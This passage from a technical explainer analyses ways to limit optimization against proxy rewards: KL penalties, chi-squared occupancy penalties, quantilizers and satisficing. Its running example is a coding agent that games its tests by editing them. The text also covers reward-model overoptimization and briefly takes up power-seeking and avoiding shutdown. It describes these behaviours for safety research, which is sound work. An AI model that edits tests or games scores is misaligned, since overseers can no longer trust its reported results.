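$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically and infinite if the agent ever does something the base policy never does. In the running example, an agent that always repairs honestly is $\log(1/0.399)$, or 0.92 nats, from the base policy. One that always edits the tests is $\log(1/0.001)$, or 6.9 nats, from it, which equals the 10 bits it scored on Yudkowsky's scale.

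### How KL became a measure of optimization

KL divergence owes its role to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict their preferences, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is most reliable on answers like those people compared, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $r$ is the reward, the language model learns to maximize

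$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the divergence to track how much optimization had taken place. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its preferences served to train smaller reward models, and the researchers optimized language models against those while recording what the large one thought of the results. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true score followed

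$$d\,(a - b\,d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n, \qquad d\,(a - b\log d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning,}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The researchers chose the first formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same divergence, which is encouraging for anyone who wants one cap to suit several models.

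Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. A model can change in ways unrelated to the score, which adds divergence without adding optimization, and a well-targeted change can transform its behaviour while adding little divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Models with small KL budgets relied more on simple features such as answer length, so a tight budget doesn't ensure a model improves in the ways people care about.

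Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain where the square root comes from. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the base policy chooses without regard to reward. A policy at most $K$ nats away can then improve the average true reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

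Two nats allow a gain of at most two standard deviations, and doubling the gain takes eight nats. The amount of preference data also limits the gain. With $M$ comparisons and a share $p$ of the possible answers relevant to any one prompt, the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, however large the KL budget. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful budget by at most about 2.3 nats. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. Developers can use this limit to choose a budget when the score comes from human comparisons, but not when it comes from a test suite.

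### The divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence of best-of-n with the formula

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which many papers treated as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always returns the better one, the divergence is only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

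The gap comes from ties. Once one candidate has the top score, further candidates with the same score don't make the selection any stronger. If different outputs always get different scores, ties occur only when the model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is then accurate as long as $n^2$ times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1. Long texts often meet that condition, but the running example has only three score levels:

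| Candidates | Formula (nats) | Actual divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.05 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 6.91 |

With 1,000 candidates, for instance, the agent edits the tests 63.2% of the time and repairs honestly 36.8% of the time, so the divergence is $0.632\log(632) + 0.368\log(0.368/0.399)$. A developer who relied on the formula would overestimate the divergence. This is safer than underestimating it, but could rule out harmless search.

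### What a limit on the average allows

KL divergence is an average over everything the agent does, so ordinary behaviour can offset a large change in something rare. The cheapest way to edit the tests more often is to leave the mix of other attempts as it was. If edits rise to a share $s$ of attempts, the divergence is

$$s\log\frac{s}{0.001} + (1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{0.999}.$$

| Share of attempts that edit the tests | Divergence (nats) |
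|---|---|
| 0.1% (base policy) | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 2.76 |
| 75% | 4.62 |
| 100% | 6.91 |

A budget of 4.6 nats allows the agent to edit the tests about 75% of the time, which is 750 times as often as before, and another 2.3 nats would allow it to edit them every time. Although 4.6 is the logarithm of 100, an action can become more than 100 times as likely because the budget limits only the average log ratio. A quantilizer limits the largest ratio, so the same factor of 100 would hold edits to 10%.

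Tightening the cap only partly prevents cheating. The smallest cap that lets the agent repair honestly every time, 0.92 nats, also lets it edit the tests in 21% of attempts. The problem is worse on harder tasks. If the base policy finds a complete repair once in a million attempts, an agent that always finds one diverges by 13.8 nats, twice as much as an agent that always cheats.

Developers use a penalty more often than a cap, and a penalty sets no fixed limit. The best policy under the penalty is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the same formula that Cross and colleagues use for optimizing power, with $k = 1/\beta$. Suppose the rewards are 0 for fixing nothing, 0.5 for an honest repair and 1 for a test edit. The agent then edits the tests 2.6% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$, 27% at 0.1 and 98% at 0.05. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if the base policy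 produces two outputs equally often, only their rewards determine which one the trained model produces more often. The penalty therefore does not protect against a hack that the base policy already produces as often as honest work.

The averaging period also matters. If an attempt runs to 2,000 tokens, a policy that always edits the tests diverges from the base policy by about 0.0035 nats per token. A monitor that reports divergence per token could easily miss it.

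### Heavy-tailed errors in the score

The square-root law of Aouad and colleagues depends on extreme rewards being very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens when extreme rewards are more common. They write the proxy score as usefulness plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. They prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy.

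Suppose, for example, that the base policy's score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and that all the extreme scores are errors. An agent raises the share of outputs scoring above $t$ to $10/t$, which adds more than 10 points to its average. With $t = 1{,}000$, that share is 1% of outputs, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. With $t = 100{,}000$, it is one output in 10,000, and the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. By choosing ever higher values of $t$, the agent can get the same gain with ever less divergence, without becoming more useful. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same 10 points would require a divergence of about 10 nats at any large $t$.

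Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and usefulness are independent and light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy more and more useful. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for their bad case, in which usefulness stays at the base policy's level and the optimization is wasted. Their assumptions exclude errors that grow because the agent is doing damage.

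They expect a hard cap on KL to lead to much the same result as the bad case. If an agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how extreme the hacks are, more extreme hacks use more of the allowed divergence, so it has to use less elsewhere. Once its score is high, lowering the quality of its ordinary answers reduces the score much less than hacking less often would.

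Existing reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the base policy by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. A score with an upper limit, such as the share of tests passed, can't have heavy tails. The problem matters more for agents whose score is open-ended, such as money earned or pages viewed.

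Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, confirm that KL limits can fail in this way and propose Rényi divergence instead. For an order $\alpha$ above 1, it is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence as its order $\alpha$ approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to behaviours that the agent has made much more likely. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a family of heavy tails that still fall faster than any power of the score. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher orders kept proxy and true reward closer together than KL did.

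### When the base policy is an imitation

A cap on divergence is most attractive when people trust the base policy. But a language model's base policy is usually a learned imitation of people, which gives some probability to things they would never do. Suppose the programmers whose work a model learned from never edit tests, but the model edits them once in a thousand attempts. The programmers' behaviour is then only 0.001 nats from the model's, so the imitation looks excellent. Yet an agent that always edits the tests is 6.9 nats from the model and infinitely far from the programmers.

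Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that this gap can be dangerous even with an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives shorter explanations more weight. They show that after an event that has never happened before, some policy can reach a target score as close to the maximum as one likes while its divergence from the imitator stays below a low limit. The limit depends on the length of the shortest computer program that can describe the scoring rule, the event and the target score. It doesn't depend on how safe the imitated people were or how long the agent goes on acting.

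The proof shows why simple behaviours add little divergence. For any explanation of what people do, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave this way until the new event and then maximize the score. Past data can't distinguish the two, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator must give the longer explanation at least about a millionth of the weight of the original. The agent can then adopt that behaviour with a total divergence of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

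More training data leaves fewer events without precedent, but it hardly raises the safe budget, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows extremely slowly.

Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base policy and the environment. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student, played by Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. The researchers built the agent so that it could not exceed a fixed KL budget over a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its blank replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, silence was the likely continuation under the base policy, so it added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly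 its whole budget on the same strategy and partly succeeded.

When GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. A behaviour that uses 10 nats of divergence would appear in roughly one in 22,000 of the base policy's conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. When they made conversations longer without raising the limit on total divergence, the agent stayed silent at least as often, although its divergence per token was lower. They advise developers to track total divergence.

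The experiment supports the argument about simple behaviours that require little divergence from the base policy. It doesn't show that the highest-scoring strategies are generally simple, and the theorem applies to an idealized imitator that nobody could build. The silent teacher was also only unhelpful. Still, 10 nats is not an especially large limit, and it allowed enough divergence to derail the conversation.

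Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy as a remedy. It uses several plausible explanations of the trusted behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help the rest of the time. If the true explanation is one of those used, an agent within a given KL budget of this policy is also within that budget of the trusted people's behaviour. Requests for help become rare over time. No one yet knows how to build such a policy at the scale of a language model.

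### Comparing where agents end up

A KL penalty usually compares what two policies would do next in the same situation, but small differences in each action can add up to a very different result. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy score rewards saving money on insulin, so a trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step. Each dose is close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

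They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is how often it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL with chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1,$$

where $\mu_0$ belongs to the base policy. KL grows with the logarithm of how much likelier a behaviour has become, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed example above, moving $t$ from 1,000 to 100,000 cut the KL divergence by a factor of more than 60, but it raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 10 million. In the running example, a chi-squared cap that just allows the agent to repair honestly every time allows test edits in 4% of attempts, where the equivalent KL cap allows 21%.

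The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees an improvement in what the designers want. If proxy and true reward have a correlation of $\rho$ under the base policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose the true reward in the running example is 0.5 for an honest repair and 0 for anything else, and the proxy reward differs only in giving 1 for a test edit. The correlation is 0.99, because edits are so rare.

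| Agent | Proxy gain | Deduction for divergence | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repairs honestly | 1.22 | 0.16 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| Always edits the tests | 3.25 | 4.06 | None | −0.81 |

The theorem separates the two agents well only because the calculation includes the rare edits. A developer who estimated the correlation from a sample containing none of these edits would get exactly 1, and the deduction would be zero.

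Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in four realistic settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best strength of each penalty, and higher is better:

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL between action choices | Chi-squared between states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
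| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Much of the improvement came from comparing visited states rather than from using chi-squared. For glucose control, KL between the states and actions visited reached −48.9, nearly as good as chi-squared. In chatbot training, the two kinds of comparison are the same because each complete answer counts as a single action, and the difference between the penalties was small. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of comparison to differ for agents that use tools over many turns.

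Occupancy measures are harder to work with because the divergence between them can't be calculated directly in a complex environment. The researchers instead estimated it by training a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The method can also fail when a real improvement differs from the base policy as much as a hack does. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that hacked the reward and one trained on the true reward. It then looked for a chi-squared penalty that would rank the policy trained on the true reward first. Each world was tested with two ways of choosing actions, and in four of the eight cases no penalty strength worked in any of ten runs.

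### Changes of wording and changes of action

For a language model, the behaviour $y$ in the KL formula is normally a piece of text, and many texts lead to the same action. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separate the two with the chain rule for KL divergence. If $a$ is the action that the harness carries out after reading the text, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{text}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{actions}) + \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{wording given } a)\big].$$

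Suppose the base policy opens with a certain greeting once in a thousand attempts, regardless of what it does next. If an agent always opens with that greeting but otherwise behaves like the base policy, its text diverges from the base policy's by 6.9 nats. An agent that always edits the tests, which the base policy also does once in a thousand attempts, diverges by the same amount if its wording is otherwise unchanged. Reasoning tokens are also text, so a model that learns to reason in a new style can use up a KL budget while running the same commands.

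Neither term can be negative, so a cap on divergence in text also caps divergence in actions. But a developer who raises the cap to make room for harmless changes in style also makes room for harmful changes in action. Capping only the divergence in actions would avoid this, but that divergence is harder to measure. For text, a developer with access to both models can compute the probability each assigns to a text and average the log ratio over a sample of the agent's runs. The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of every text that would trigger it. The developer usually has to estimate this sum by sampling, which is difficult when the action is rare.

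### Choosing a base policy for a trained agent

Chatbot developers usually take the model from just before reinforcement learning as the base policy. The choice is harder for an agent whose skills come largely from reinforcement learning. The earlier model may rarely complete a long task, so competent work would count as a large departure. The trained agent would be a more capable base policy, but if it has learned to cheat, cheating would count as only a small departure.

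Laidlaw and colleagues say that the proxy should correlate with the true reward on what the base policy does, and that the policy should be good enough to serve as the minimum acceptable standard. A developer could therefore audit several saved versions of the agent and choose one that does useful work and rarely cheats. They could also discard the attempts they recognize as cheating, though this doesn't help with hacks they can't recognize. In the running example, removing the test edits barely changes the base policy, but any test edit then makes the divergence infinite.

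Some training methods move the base policy as the agent improves. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that resetting the reference model during training led to solutions where the reward was more accurate. Their method steers training towards such solutions without relying on distance from a reference, and it did better than a KL penalty across their experiments.

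Resetting the base policy may be useful in training, but it makes a cap ineffective. Suppose an agent may move 0.92 nats from its base policy, and its new policy then becomes the base. If it uses each round's allowance to increase test edits, their share rises from 0.1% to 21% in the first round, 84% in the second and 100% in the third. Every round stays within the limit, but the agent ends up 6.9 nats from its original policy. A cap therefore has to measure divergence from one fixed reference, and replacing that reference requires a new audit.

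The definition of the base policy also has to include the harness. Mu and colleagues trained a small model to complete simple tasks on web pages, then reversed the order of the fields describing each page. The contents and the best actions stayed the same, but the model's preferred action changed in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Changing the prompt format can therefore change the base policy even when the weights stay the same, so an agent could stay within a cap measured against one format and exceed a cap measured against the other.

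## Limiting how extreme the outcome may be

A cap on average divergence lets an agent make one rare behaviour hundreds of times as common, as long as it acts normally otherwise. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits how much more common each behaviour can become. Other designs also try to limit how extreme the result is, by stopping the agent at a target or penalizing it for side effects.

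### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer ranks the actions the base policy might take by proxy score. It keeps the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability, then samples from them in proportion to their probability under the base policy. At $q=1$ it copies the base policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it tends towards picking the highest-scoring action the base policy could take. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer built on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

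In the running example with $q=0.01$, the best 1% of attempts consists of the test edits, which are 0.1% of all attempts, and honest repairs, which fill the other 0.9%. One pick in ten is therefore a test edit. Other settings give these results:

| $q$ | Fixes nothing | Honest repair | Test edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
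| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The best setting is $q = 0.4$, which removes every failed attempt and leaves one test edit in 400. Lowering $q$ further only replaces repairs with test edits.

According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, such as a language model restricted to high-scoring outputs. A developer can approximate this for $q=0.01$ by running 1,000 attempts in a sandbox, ranking them by test score with ties broken at random, and picking one of the top ten at random.

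### Why the risk grows by at most 1/q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the short proof. Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the base policy takes action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions inside the selected part become $1/q$ times as likely, actions outside it get probability zero, and an action on the boundary falls somewhere between. So for every action,

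$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that the action does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

Expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base policy. This bound holds however the proxy score is wrong, and it doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful or even what kind of harm to look for.

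The guarantee is much stronger than a cap on KL divergence of the same size. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ diverges from its base policy by at most $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, and by exactly that much if no two attempts tie. A policy limited only by a KL cap of 4.6 nats could edit the tests in about 75% of attempts. Because of ties, the quantilizer in the running example diverges by only 1.2 nats, but a KL cap of that size would still allow a policy to edit the tests in about 25% of attempts.

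Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest average score of any policy with the same limit on worst-case harm. If an adversary could choose where the hidden harm lies after seeing the agent's policy, it would attach all of it to the action whose probability had grown by the largest factor over the base policy. Limiting the worst case therefore means limiting that factor, and a quantilizer scores highest because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. Carey points out that a common alternative, choosing the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour, has no such limit. When there are very many possible actions, each has a tiny probability under the base policy, so always choosing one multiplies its probability enormously.

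Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar but weaker guarantee. An output is selected only if at least one of the $n$ draws produces it, so its probability grows at most $n$-fold. A quantilizer with $q=0.02$ has the same average rank as best-of-99, but it can multiply harm by at most 50, compared with 99 for best-of-99.

The guarantee fails if the base policy's actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose 99% of its actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 99, so the average is zero. If the harmful actions have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ takes only those and does a harm of 99 every time. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to cover this case by subtracting a term that grows with the largest possible hidden benefit. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the base policy exactly has any guarantee. If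 harms are limited but benefits aren't, either copying or full optimization has a better guarantee than anything between them.

### How safe the base policy has to be

Multiplying a risk by 100 is acceptable only if the risk was very small to begin with. Suppose the base policy wipes a company's database once in a million attempts, at a cost of \$10 million, so the expected loss is \$10 per attempt. With $q=0.01$, the expected loss could reach \$1,000, which is more than many software repairs are worth. This worst case requires the wipe to score well. If the wipe scores no better than fixing nothing, a quantilizer with $q=0.4$ never selects it.

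A base policy that often behaves badly is a more serious problem. In the earlier variant that repairs honestly in 30% of attempts and edits the tests in another 30%, every quantilizer with $q$ of 0.3 or less edits the tests every time. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody has inspected each apple. It then asks where anyone would get a distribution they can trust. For language-model agents, the obvious candidate is an earlier version of the model, but a developer has to measure how often that version behaves badly.

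A base policy can also be too random. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that quantilizers tend to seek power when their base policy chooses uniformly among the possible outcomes. Suppose, for example, that there are four equally likely outcomes and the agent is switched off in only one of them. Averaged over every way of ranking the four, a quantilizer is switched off a quarter of the time, whatever $q$ is, because it stays on in most of the outcomes it could favour. The thesis conjectures that the same tendency holds whenever each outcome in the larger group (here, those where the agent stays on) is at least as likely as any in the smaller one. A base policy modelled on people who routinely let others switch them off, or hand over their work when asked, wouldn't meet that condition.

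### Repeated choices

A quantilizer limits the risk of a single choice, but an agent makes many choices. MIRI's summary mentions repeated games as a setting where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. Suppose a harmful plan takes five commands, and at each step the base policy has a 10% chance of choosing the plan's next command. The base policy then completes the plan once in 100,000 attempts on average. If the harness applies $q=0.1$ to each command separately, and the plan's next command looks best each time, the agent completes the plan on every attempt. If the harness applies $q=0.1$ to complete attempts instead, the agent completes the plan at most once in 10,000 attempts on average.

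What the harness ranks therefore matters a great deal. The harness can rank complete attempts by a coding agent in a sandbox, because it can throw away the ones it doesn't use. An agent that sends emails or places orders can't make 100 attempts and keep one.

Risk also adds up over separate tasks. With $q=0.1$ the agent in the running example edits the tests in 1% of tasks, so the chance that it does so at least once in 100 tasks is 63%. If the base policy does harm with probability $\varepsilon$ and a developer will accept a total chance $\delta$ over $T$ tasks, it is enough that

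$$q \ge \frac{T\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With a base rate of 0.1% and a tolerance of 20%, this gives $q=0.5$ for 100 tasks and $q=5$ for 1,000 tasks. The second value is impossible because $q$ can't exceed 1. The base policy alone would edit the tests once on average in 1,000 tasks, so this bound can't be used to show that any quantilizer built on that policy stays within the tolerance.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The paper treats the unknown harm as a hidden penalty in the reward and chooses a policy for the whole sequence. Its algorithm's running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, so quantilizing a sequence is not fundamentally harder than optimizing it. This answers the objection in principle, but the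 method needs a finite list of states and the probability of every transition between them, which nobody has for an agent with access to a real computer.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

There is also an argument that a quantilizer is nearly equivalent to a perfect optimizer limited to a few bits of output. If so, quantilizing would add little to the old idea of controlling an AI by restricting its output. The argument compares an optimizer limited to $n$ bits with a quantilizer that has $q=2^{-n}$, and it covers both directions of the equivalence.

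If the base policy generates strategies at random, bit by bit, about one in $2^n$ of them will begin with the same bits as the best strategy an optimizer can write in $n$ bits. That strategy therefore makes up about $2^{-n}$ of what the base policy does, and a quantilizer with $q$ slightly below $2^{-n}$ must do at least as well. Conversely, in a long numbered list of random strategies, one of the first $2^n$ or so will probably be in the top $2^{-n}$, and its number takes about $n$ bits to write. So an optimizer with a few more bits can name a strategy as good as one the quantilizer might pick.

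The running example offers a way to test this. One limited optimizer sees $2^n$ numbered attempts by the base policy and outputs the number of the best. Another writes its choice in a code matched to the base policy, where an attempt with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An honest repair then takes 1.3 bits and a test edit takes almost exactly 10. These are the chances of a test edit:

| Bits allowed | Quantilizer with $q=2^{-n}$ | Optimizer choosing from a numbered list | Optimizer using a matched code |
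|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 7 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 64% | 100% |

The optimizer with the numbered list is best-of-$n$, and it behaves much like the quantilizer. The optimizer with the matched code changes abruptly at 10 bits instead of gradually, but it becomes dangerous at about the same point. The claimed equivalence is therefore roughly right when the output code reflects the base policy. It does not hold for a limit on the length of an agent's messages in ordinary text, because the commands that edit a test file may be much shorter than an honest repair.

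Even where the equivalence holds, it doesn't show that quantilizers fail. In the running example, $q=0.4$ corresponds to 1.3 bits of choice, which is enough to get an honest repair almost every time. An optimizer that can add 1.3 bits to otherwise ordinary behaviour is not very threatening. The argument is a much stronger objection to quantilizers when the base policy is random noise. The random file changes in the earlier baseline disable the tests a million times as often as they repair the code. With that base policy, no value of $q$ gives an honest repair more than once in a million tasks, and any $q$ small enough to raise the score reliably does so by disabling the tests.

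### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019, on game-playing agents rather than language models. In each of three simulated tasks the agent received a misleading score:

| Task | What the designer wanted | Score the agent received | What full optimization did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley to the finish quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
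| Hopper | Move a simulated robot forward without falling | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score well without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The base policy came from 901 recorded human runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by the misleading score and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction. For comparison, he trained one agent to imitate all the runs and another to maximize the score.

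The maximizing agents earned high scores but did badly at the real task in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ was also clearly better than plain imitation at Hopper, but larger values of $q$ made little difference there, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games.

The results also matched the theory poorly. Only Video Pinball met the conditions of Taylor's theorem, since trapping the ball could only lower the true score. Yet quantilizing helped most in Hopper, where the theorem did not apply. Carey notes that the theorem covers an exact quantilizer, while his networks learned an approximation from a limited number of runs. A language-model developer who samples and ranks attempts avoids the second training step but still relies on a limited sample.

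### Setting q by how reliable the score is

Most work on quantilizers leaves the choice of $q$ to the designer. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied a quantilizing agent with a threshold set by hand, and did not settle when an agent could adjust the threshold itself. *Embedded Agency* warns that when the setting is chosen by trial and error, performance seems to improve while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

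A more principled approach is to derive $q$ from how reliable the proxy score is. The argument reuses the guarantee, with the error of the score in place of harm. If the score is wrong by at most $k$ on average under the base policy, it is wrong by at most $k/q$ on average under the quantilizer. The true value is therefore at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{score}] - \frac{k}{q},$$

and the developer picks the $q$ that makes this as large as possible.

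A tighter bound on the score's error justifies stronger optimization. Suppose the task is easier than in the running example. The base policy fixes nothing in 55% of attempts, repairs half the faults in 39.9%, repairs everything honestly in 5% and edits the tests in 0.1%. The score is the share of failing tests that now pass. If an audit shows that the average error is at most 0.001, the best choice is $q=0.051$. The agent then always gets full marks, 2% of the time by editing the tests, and the guaranteed true value is 0.98. If the audit is too small to rule out an average error of 0.05, the same $q$ guarantees only 0.02, and the best choice is the weaker optimization of $q=0.45$, which guarantees 0.45.

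The calculation needs an upper limit on the error, not an estimate. An audit of 1,000 attempts could easily contain no test edits, and a developer who concluded the error was zero would set $q$ as low as possible. The 95% upper limit after such an audit is about 0.003, which still allows $q=0.051$ and guarantees 0.94. The rule also assumes deployment resembles the audited work. It does not remove the temptation to optimize slightly harder than the calculation allows, since each small increase would usually appear to improve results.

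Other versions use more detailed knowledge of the errors. If the developer can model how uncertain each attempt's score is, the best policy sometimes leaves out the highest scores because they are too uncertain, so it isn't always a quantilizer. The penalty on unusual answers that Yu and colleagues use in best-of-$n$ rests on similar reasoning. The penalty works if it is small for typical answers and at least as large as the scoring error for unusual ones. They trained it only on school maths, but it also helped on the two harder sets of questions. HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues use to find their hacking threshold, can allow more optimization than the worst-case rule.

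### Stopping at a target

An agent can also avoid extremes by stopping once the result is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), it differs from an approximation to maximizing that uses less computation, because a satisficing agent behaves differently once it has reached the acceptable range.

For an agent that makes independent attempts until one reaches the target, this is a form of quantilizing. The result is a random pick from all the attempts that reach the target, so $q$ is the share of the base policy's attempts that do. In the running example, a target of "more tests pass than before" gives $q=0.4$. The agent needs two or three attempts on average, and the result is a test edit once in 400 tasks. With a target of "all tests pass", $q=0.001$, the agent needs 1,000 attempts on average, and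 the result is always a test edit.

So a target limits optimization only if honest work can reach it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* studies a simple learning rule that shows the effect of an unreachable one. The rule values each option by

$$(\text{share of past trials}) \times (\text{average result} - \text{target}).$$

Suppose two options both average 0.9, and the agent has used one in 60% of trials and the other in 20%. With a target of 0.8, their values are 0.06 and 0.02, so the agent stays with the more familiar option. With a target of 1.0, their values are −0.06 and −0.02, so the agent switches to the less familiar one. If no option reaches the target, the agent never settles on one. A coding agent that keeps looking for other ways to pass the tests after honest work has stalled is in a similar position.

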